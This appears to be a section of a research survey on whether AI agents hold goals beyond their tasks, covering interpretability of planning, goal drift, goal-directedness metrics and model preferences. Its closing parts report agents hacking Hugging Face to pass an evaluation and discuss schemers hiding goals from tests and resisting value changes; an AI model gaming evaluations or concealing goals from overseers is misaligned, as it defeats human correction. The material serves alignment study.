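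Looking inside a system can sometimes show whether it has a goal. The chess program and the lookup table play the same moves, but their code is different. The program represents a target (checkmate), evaluates positions by how likely they are to lead there, and picks moves by comparing those evaluations. The table does none of this. A trained network has no labelled parts, so researchers have to work out which of its *activations* (the numbers it computes as it processes an input), if any, represent a target, evaluate outcomes or select actions.

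### Networks that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is itself an optimiser, since it searches for parameters that score well. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective a *mesa-objective*. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the network is one level below the training process that produced it. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a second agent inside it.

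The definition excludes many systems. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so. Networks that classify images generally don't qualify as optimisers, and neither do most plants, which follow rules of thumb that evolution selected. The thermostat, the lookup table and a stamp agent that is only a bundle of learned responses don't qualify either, even if the agent collects many stamps.

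Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is what a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Shah's objection to coherence arguments uses the same reasoning, that any behaviour can be described as optimising some objective. The mesa-objective depends on the algorithm the network runs, so two agents that behave identically in training can have different mesa-objectives, or one of them can have none.

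This idea of a goal is stricter than Ngo and colleagues', which allows the predictions and preferences to be implicit. A network might choose actions for their results without scoring a set of alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. The definition also doesn't require a long time horizon. The chess program is an optimiser although its objective stops at the end of the game, so finding a mesa-optimiser would not in itself show that a network has a long goal horizon.

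### Learned plans in Sokoban

The most thorough search for planning inside a network trained on rewards used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a game-playing agent built without a simulator of the game or a planning procedure. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries information from one move to the next, and it ran three rounds of computation before each move. The researchers said they would count it as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

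The first experiments used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a weighted sum of a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later be pushed off that square and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. These probes did far better than probes that were given only the board, so the network had evidently computed much of the answer itself.

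The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent started on an obvious route, found it blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or switched a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it began, the routes became more accurate with further rounds of computation.

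To test whether these plans caused the agent's behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the agent's activations, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They did this in 200 levels where the agent had two possible routes and 200 where a box did. For comparison, they added patterns from random probes, scaled to a similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

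| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random patterns varied widely, but the difference was large, especially in the third layer. The agent was following the plan that the researchers had written into its activations.

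Those levels were simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same type on much harder ones, and could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the represented direction of a box, the agent's behaviour changed in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all the other directions and counted a success with any of them. When they stopped interfering, the agent usually made a better plan and followed that instead. The agent also sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so, apparently because training had taught it to take extra time for planning.

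Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found they could read the plan without a probe. Each layer of the network contains 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square. In some of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means that the network will push a box there in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%.

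The researchers also described how the network builds a plan. Learned connections extend a path about one square at a time from a box or a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

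Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this agent is a mesa-optimiser. The numbers in its path channels work partly as an evaluation, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. This evaluation differs slightly from the reward. During training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, but the numbers don't measure path length. The agent prefers short paths only because they usually connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

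It is less certain that the Sokoban network meets the 2019 definition. The earlier study found no sign that the network generated several plans and chose the one with the highest predicted value, though this finding was held with low confidence. The later work did find rival routes and a mechanism for choosing between them, but the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score, so the network has "an explicitly represented objective" only in a loose sense. Still, it has a recognisable version of all three parts: a target, an evaluation and a way of selecting actions.

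The network's plans also seem limited to the current puzzle. Some channels predict moves from ten steps ahead until the end of the level, but they refer to squares on the current board, and the researchers reported nothing in the network about later puzzles. Here outcome-based learning produced a planner without any sign of a goal that extends beyond the episode. We would expect this, because no puzzle in training affected the next, and it shows that evidence of planning is not evidence of a lasting objective.

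### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write most of a line of verse before choosing a rhyme word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers used a second network to break the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the middle to lead up to it.

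The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time, and often rearranged the whole line to reach it. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect at any token other than the line break. This goes further than pre-caching, since the word the model had represented in advance affected the words it wrote before reaching it. But the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they investigated, and the plan extended only to the end of a line.

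The much smaller Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no evidence that it had planned the ending. It seems to have improvised the last word when it got there, by combining cues about sound and theme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of openly available models at more than ten sizes. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from activations at the first word of the new line. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

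They then used *activation patching*, which runs a network on two inputs and copies some of its activations from one run into the other. If the line break holds the plan, copying its activations from a poem with a different rhyme should change the ending. In Gemma-3-27B, this happened up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, accounted for about 90% of this effect. In every other model, patching the line break did almost nothing. Those models used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme, even though a probe could also detect the rhyme at the line break.

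### What a probe can miss

A network can therefore contain information that it doesn't use. Information about the rhyme may appear at the line break simply because the model attends to the previous word there, without any later step using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing. Similarly, a probe for the Sokoban agent's own future movements scored 72.3 out of 100 for prediction, but using the probe to edit the activations changed the agent's action in only 7.1% of cases.

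*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found, using artificial tasks, that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the task didn't require it. A more informative method is to remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

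A flexible probe can also score well by memorising its training examples instead of reading anything from the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check for this, in which the probe also has to learn random labels that only memorisation could reproduce. The difference between its scores on the real and random labels is called *selectivity*. A probe that gets 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90% score is weak evidence about the network.

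A probe might also predict an agent's future behaviour without finding a representation of it. In a network without randomness, the input determines all the activations, so the probe might work out the agent's next moves from a copy of the input preserved in the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore holds that finding a representation of the future requires comparing the probe's results with what a probe could reconstruct without the network's help. Bush and colleagues made such a comparison with their board-only probes.

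*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening. Interventions also need controls, because a large enough change to the activations can make an agent act at random, and some random actions will look like successes.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal and colleagues, combined behavioural tests with probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid one move at a time, and it saw the whole grid as text, with one token per square. The grids ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 and from open rooms to mazes with no circular paths. The researchers made ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, ran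 the model ten times on each grid, and compared its moves with the best possible ones.

The model always moved optimally in open grids but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Its accuracy fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect these results from an agent that was trying to reach the goal but had limited ability.

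The results were less clear in grids with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. The 75% figure is hard to interpret alone, because a wrong move can lead towards a key by accident. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally good and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in otherwise identical grids without a key.

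Langosco and colleagues' maze agent also collected useless keys, but it had learned to do so from rewards for opening chests. Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B associates keys with progress because of what it learned about games in training, and that the instructions in the prompt don't fully override it. The result shows that an influence from training can compete with the goal someone has just given the model, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal of collecting keys.

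The researchers next looked for a map of the grid in the model's activations, just before it began to reason about its move. A linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares correctly in 11-by-11 grids, but a small neural network identified 75.7%. The decoded maps showed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but represented the walls poorly.

If the model has a mistaken map, a bad move might be sensible given what it believes. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map that a probe decoded from it. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from faulty beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because there are only four possible moves, so a move that is wrong on one map will often be right on a slightly different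 one by chance. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did, perhaps because the probe had to choose a single position for the agent and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions explained more of the moves, but extra candidates would do that whether or not this explanation is right.

To look for plans, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to predict all ten at once, so it couldn't build a plausible path from its own earlier answers. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier activations did better for the first five moves together, with all five correct in 7.3% of predictions. Random guessing would get about 0.1%, but that is a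 lenient comparison because routes often run straight for several squares. Larger decoders didn't consistently do better, which makes it less likely that the decoder was solving the maze by itself.

The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. Reasoning seems to replace a broad picture of the grid and a rough longer plan with information about the next move, so the moment just before an action may be a poor time to look for long-range goals.

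Arghal and colleagues could not establish that the model used these maps. In preliminary patching experiments, they copied in activations from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Patching single layers at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. The evidence that this model plans towards the goal is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban agents.

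### A world model is not a goal

We can sometimes prove that an agent has information about the future without examining its internals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can be given many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, the agent observes all of it, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a failure rate below 1.

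A *world model* here is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that anyone who can observe which actions the agent would choose for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals, and at most about 0.05 for one that can handle 201.

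In the proof, an observer gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a letter to a stamp collector gets a reply. The observer tells the stamp agent either to press a blue button and then get at most 30 replies to 100 letters, or to press a red button and then get more than 30. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely result. The observer raises the threshold from 30 until the agent switches buttons. If it switches at about 40, roughly 40% of letters get replies. The agent couldn't choose well across all these goals unless its policy somehow contained that reply rate.

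Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random.

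A second theorem covers myopic agents, which are competent only at goals they must achieve with their next action. Even a perfect myopic agent's choices put no limits on P. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, and the best of two actions is the same whether their chances of success are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. A myopic agent may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one. "Myopic" here describes what the agent can do rather than how it learned, so an agent that became good at long sequences through short-range feedback would fall under the first theorem.

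The theorem is about the competence horizon, and it doesn't show that competent agents must have long-range goals. Its agents pursue whatever goal someone gives them. The theorem also proves only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. And an observer has to know the agent's goal to recover the model, so this method can't reveal an unknown goal.

### What would a long goal horizon look like inside?

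Suppose researchers can read a forecast of next year's album from the stamp agent's activations. The agent may have made this forecast only because a dealer mentioned next year. To show that the forecast reflects a goal, the researchers would have to change it and see whether the agent changes what it gives up today. For instance, they could make the agent forecast a much larger album next year if it accepts the dealer's offer, while leaving tonight's count and the dealer's promise unchanged. If an agent that had been refusing the offer now accepts it, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the forecast affects its choice.

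A single success could still come from a habit that the word "album" triggers, so the same representation should guide different actions, such as writing letters, saving money and bidding. If the researchers make the agent expect that letters will go unanswered, it should try another way of enlarging the album. They could then vary the date of the forecasts. If forecasts for this evening affect the agent's choices but forecasts for next week don't, its goal horizon is short, however well it predicts next week. If a forecast about events after the rewarded period still changes what the agent does within that period, that would be evidence of a beyond-episode goal.

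The Sokoban agent contains a small example of what researchers might find. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel takes over. A long-range goal does not have to be stored continuously like this. An agent could work out the same goal again in each episode from its parameters or from notes it had left itself, so researchers would have to compare its activations across many episodes.

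Failing to find a long-horizon goal in a network would be weak evidence that none exists. The activations that represent the goal might be spread over many layers, or appear only in situations the researchers didn't test. A failed search would be stronger evidence if the same tools had already found a long-horizon goal that researchers deliberately trained into a similar network.

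## Do today's language-model agents have goals that outlast their tasks?

In late 2026, AI agents built from language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The ability to complete such long tasks does not imply long-range goals. A builder can spend a year on a house and lose all interest in it after the final payment. Similarly, an agent repairing a program has to pursue some aim until the program works, but it need not care about what happens afterwards.

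A language-model agent usually receives its task as text. Whoever runs the agent sets its role and goal in a *system prompt*, which is followed by messages from users and results from tools. Everything the model reads and writes during a run makes up its *context*. The context normally disappears when the run ends, while the model's parameters stay the same. A goal that outlasts the task would therefore have to come from the parameters, or from notes the agent leaves for later runs. Most experiments test how well these agents pursue the goal in the prompt, so the results give only indirect evidence about lasting goals.

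### Learning when to stop

How long an agent keeps working can depend on how much of another model's work it saw in training. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) taught a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. It learned by imitating records of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completing such tasks. The researchers trained four versions, each with a different limit on how much of each record it saw: roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Each version then attempted every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark eight times.

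| | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes after recovering from a failure | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times out of eight | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The version trained on the shortest extracts tended to give up too early. It had seen less of the later stages of a task, in which the stronger model checks its work and recovers from mistakes. The 12,000-token version had the shortest successful runs, averaging 10.8 rounds of interaction with the computer. The 16,000-token version averaged 12.7 rounds in its successful runs and succeeded no more often. Dang and colleagues interpret this as over-persistence, although longer successful runs are only indirect evidence that an agent continues unnecessarily.

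They suggest that the later parts of the records vary so much that the model needs more examples to learn from them well. Choosing those parts more carefully helped. Successful attempts at 16,000 tokens rose from 110 to 126 when they trained the model first on short extracts and then only on the continuations to which it already assigned the highest probability.

None of these versions was rewarded for finishing a task, so the experiment concerns imitation rather than outcome-based learning. But it shows why persistence is a poor sign of a lasting goal. The researchers turned an agent that stopped too soon into one that went on too long by showing it more of the same records, which gave it no goal beyond the task.

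### How hard do agents try?

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness in a way that separates the two:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the agent's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score the agent could get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the agent's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. An agent that makes full use of its abilities has a goal-directedness of 1, even if those abilities are weak.

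To estimate R*, the researchers tested each part of the task separately and simulated how well an agent with those skills would do overall. One part was measuring blocks 5 to 10 cm tall, where each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is therefore typically wrong by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 measurements by only 0.2 cm.

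All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The larger tasks' greater length didn't explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

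The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model across tasks. However, the study tested models from early 2025 and left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

The scores concern only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short, so a model that stops measuring may be following that training instead. The scores also don't measure how far ahead a model looks. An agent could use all its abilities to build a tower and have no goal that depends on the tower still standing a minute later.

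Difficulty can also make an agent look short-sighted. In the grid experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model's moves became less accurate the further it was from the goal, mainly in the larger grids. Longer routes are harder to plan, so this need not mean that the model cared less about distant goals.

### Keeping and losing an assigned goal

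Some agents start by pursuing the goal in their prompt and later depart from it, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this by having a language model manage the shares of a simulated investment fund. They instructed it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No share served both goals. The model then received news stories and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but none contained an instruction to switch.

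The researchers measured drift by comparing each model's investments with and without this pressure. A model that put 80% of its available money into the right shares without pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.2. When the system prompt gave profit as the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was low emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, generally considered the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal, so a lack of ability wasn't the only cause. Adding that the stated goal was the model's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift for every model.

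In another test, the model had to pursue profit as a means to reducing emissions, then switch to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The researchers were looking for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which a system comes to pursue a means as a permanent goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the switch after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, with minimal drift even when the emails and news stories also favoured profit. The models were generally better at buying suitable shares than at selling unsuitable ones they already held.

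Like the devaluation test on rats, this experiment removes the reason for a behaviour, here seeking profit, and checks whether the behaviour stops. Further experiments suggested that drifting models were mostly continuing a pattern. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, the models generally drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's own earlier responses with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such examples. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

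If that explanation is right, the drift is more like a habit than a new goal. But when the researchers asked the models at the end what their goal was, those that had drifted more were more likely to name the wrong one. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in most runs that combined a switch of goals with outside pressure. This could mean that its goal had changed, or that its answer also continued the pattern.

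Newer models keep to an assigned goal much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave several of them the same investment task with the profit goal, and the models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt.

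The researchers also let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched.

The two models that didn't switch behaved as a model would if it had adopted profit as its own goal. But they still had 15 steps of their own profit-seeking in the context, and may not have detected that the prompt had changed. A better test of whether the goal had outlasted the task would be to start a new run with an empty context and a neutral prompt, and check whether the model still favoured profit more than it had before the experiment. Without the old conversation, that could happen only if the model had saved notes or if training had changed its parameters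 in the meantime, and this experiment included neither.

### Do inconsistent errors mean that a model has no goal?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems that fail do so by pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or by acting in ways that serve no consistent goal. They give a model the same task many times and divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

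Bias is the difference between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes average out to the correct result.

For programming tasks, the researchers record which automatic tests each attempt passes. Suppose a model's code passes one test in 60% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average error is 0.4. The squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and error-incoherence is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, as long as the model sometimes fails. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers use a version of this calculation based on the probability the model gives each answer.

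Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On safety questions without fixed answer options, a model's answers also varied more the longer it reasoned. Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time, which we would not expect from a system with a firm and openly stated wish to keep running.

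Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

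Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen training objective.

Critics object that inconsistent errors don't show that a model lacks goals. If a model fails a test at random once in a thousand attempts, its error-incoherence is 0.999, even though it almost always achieves its goal. A stamp agent whose goal is the largest album of all time would also have a high score if its only fault was that it sometimes failed to post a letter. Consistent errors don't show that a model has the wrong goal either. A model that always fails a test because it doesn't know the programming language scores 0, the same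 as a model that has the wrong goal and deliberately breaks the program every time.

The measure also compares separate attempts, so it misses consistency within each one. An agent that picked a different goal every morning and pursued it all day would look incoherent. A good poker player could look incoherent too, because it varies its play on purpose to stop opponents from exploiting predictable habits.

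Hägele and colleagues responded to the criticism by revising their summary to say more clearly that they measure what errors look like, not how often they happen. They also reply that if a model's errors are mostly variance, its departures from the intended goal are unlikely to form one consistent plan across many copies and long periods. In their view, a scheming model's errors would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended.

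This reply works only if the schemer acts on its goal during the test. A schemer that performed well to avoid correction would make only ordinary mistakes, which could be as inconsistent as any other model's. Low bias on these tasks is therefore some evidence that a model isn't openly pursuing another goal, but little evidence that it isn't waiting to pursue one later.

The critics' other main objection is that models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty may explain the trend. Difficulty doesn't automatically produce the trend, since a harder test with a lower pass rate has lower error-incoherence in the example above. The researchers also split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors were much less consistent in the longer attempts. Critics reply that a long argument may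 make more of the answers seem plausible, which would be a property of the question and not of the model.

The experiment also doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons for unusually long when it is already likely to answer inconsistently. Averaging many answers also made errors more consistent, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt.

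The finding may reflect agents' ability to carry out long plans more than whether they have long-term goals. If small errors accumulate over many actions, an agent could have a goal that extends over years and still be unable to pursue it for a week.

### Preferences about the future

Some researchers ask models directly what they would prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to pick one. The researchers repeated each question with the options in the opposite order, then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their method, a model prefers x to y with probability

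P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much its utility varies between answers, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both have σ = 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better. For the largest models, the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) was below 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

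Mazeika and colleagues also tested time preferences by offering $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months. From each model's choices, they worked out how much it would need later to make waiting as attractive as taking the money now. GPT-4o's answers fitted a *hyperbolic* discount curve closely, and fitted the *exponential* curve used in reinforcement learning poorly. For a delay of n months, the value of a future dollar is

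1/(1 + kn) for a hyperbolic curve, and γⁿ for an exponential one.

With k = 0.1, a dollar in a year is worth 45 cents now, and a dollar in five years is worth 14 cents. An exponential curve that also gives 45 cents after one year gives only 2 cents after five. A hyperbolic curve can therefore give the distant future much more weight, which is why Mazeika and colleagues consider this result so significant.

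But hyperbolic preferences also tend to undermine long-range plans. With k = 0.1, an agent would rather have $1,500 in 30 months than $1,000 in 24. Two years later, it would rather take $1,000 immediately than wait six months for $1,500, so it can't rely on itself to keep waiting even though it cares about the distant future.

People also tend to discount the future hyperbolically, so GPT-4o may have learned to answer as a person would. It had no use for the money and gave up nothing by saying it would wait. The main analysis also left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so a good fit among the remaining models doesn't show that language models in general have stable time preferences.

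The same study found that larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which their own strong preferences would later be reversed. Such a preference concerns what happens after the conversation, so it could be a beyond-episode goal. However, Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and reproduced the consistency. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. But the paper also reports that a model can rank outcomes very consistently when asked and still not work any harder to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

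The rankings are also less stable than a high average suggests. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies in the monetary values that models gave to things, and the answers depended on the form of the question and on the model. People's answers to such questions also depend on the wording, so the inconsistencies don't show that the models have no preferences, but they make it risky to infer a goal horizon from one way of asking about dollars and months.

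*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether the inconsistencies are random noise around a single ranking. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. In simple models of one ranking with noise, it should then prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B's choices in a set of moral dilemmas broke this rule systematically, with whole groups of items that didn't fit the overall order. Language models' preferences remained inconsistent even with the prompt and option order fixed. The paper proposes that several rankings explain a model's choices better than one. If so, the preference a model expresses about next year may depend on which ranking the question triggers.

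### Long pursuits and suspected tests

Agents have also spent days pursuing aims that nobody gave them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together on hacking the company Hugging Face over several days in July 2026, apparently to pass their evaluation, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training or how training had produced this behaviour.

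If the agents wanted only to pass, their goal may have ended with the evaluation, however long they worked towards it. They would then resemble fitness-seekers, which want reward or something closely tied to it. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to risk that score for other agents. An agent that took this risk may have wanted to help its peers, or may have been following the role that others had given it. A group can also keep an aim going through shared messages after some members have finished, so that the aim outlasts any one agent's run even if no agent would have pursued it alone.

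Controlled tests could help separate these motives, but only if the agents behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Language models sometimes write that a task may be a test. This suspicion need not change a model's behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, because a model with a long-range goal would have a reason to hide that goal.

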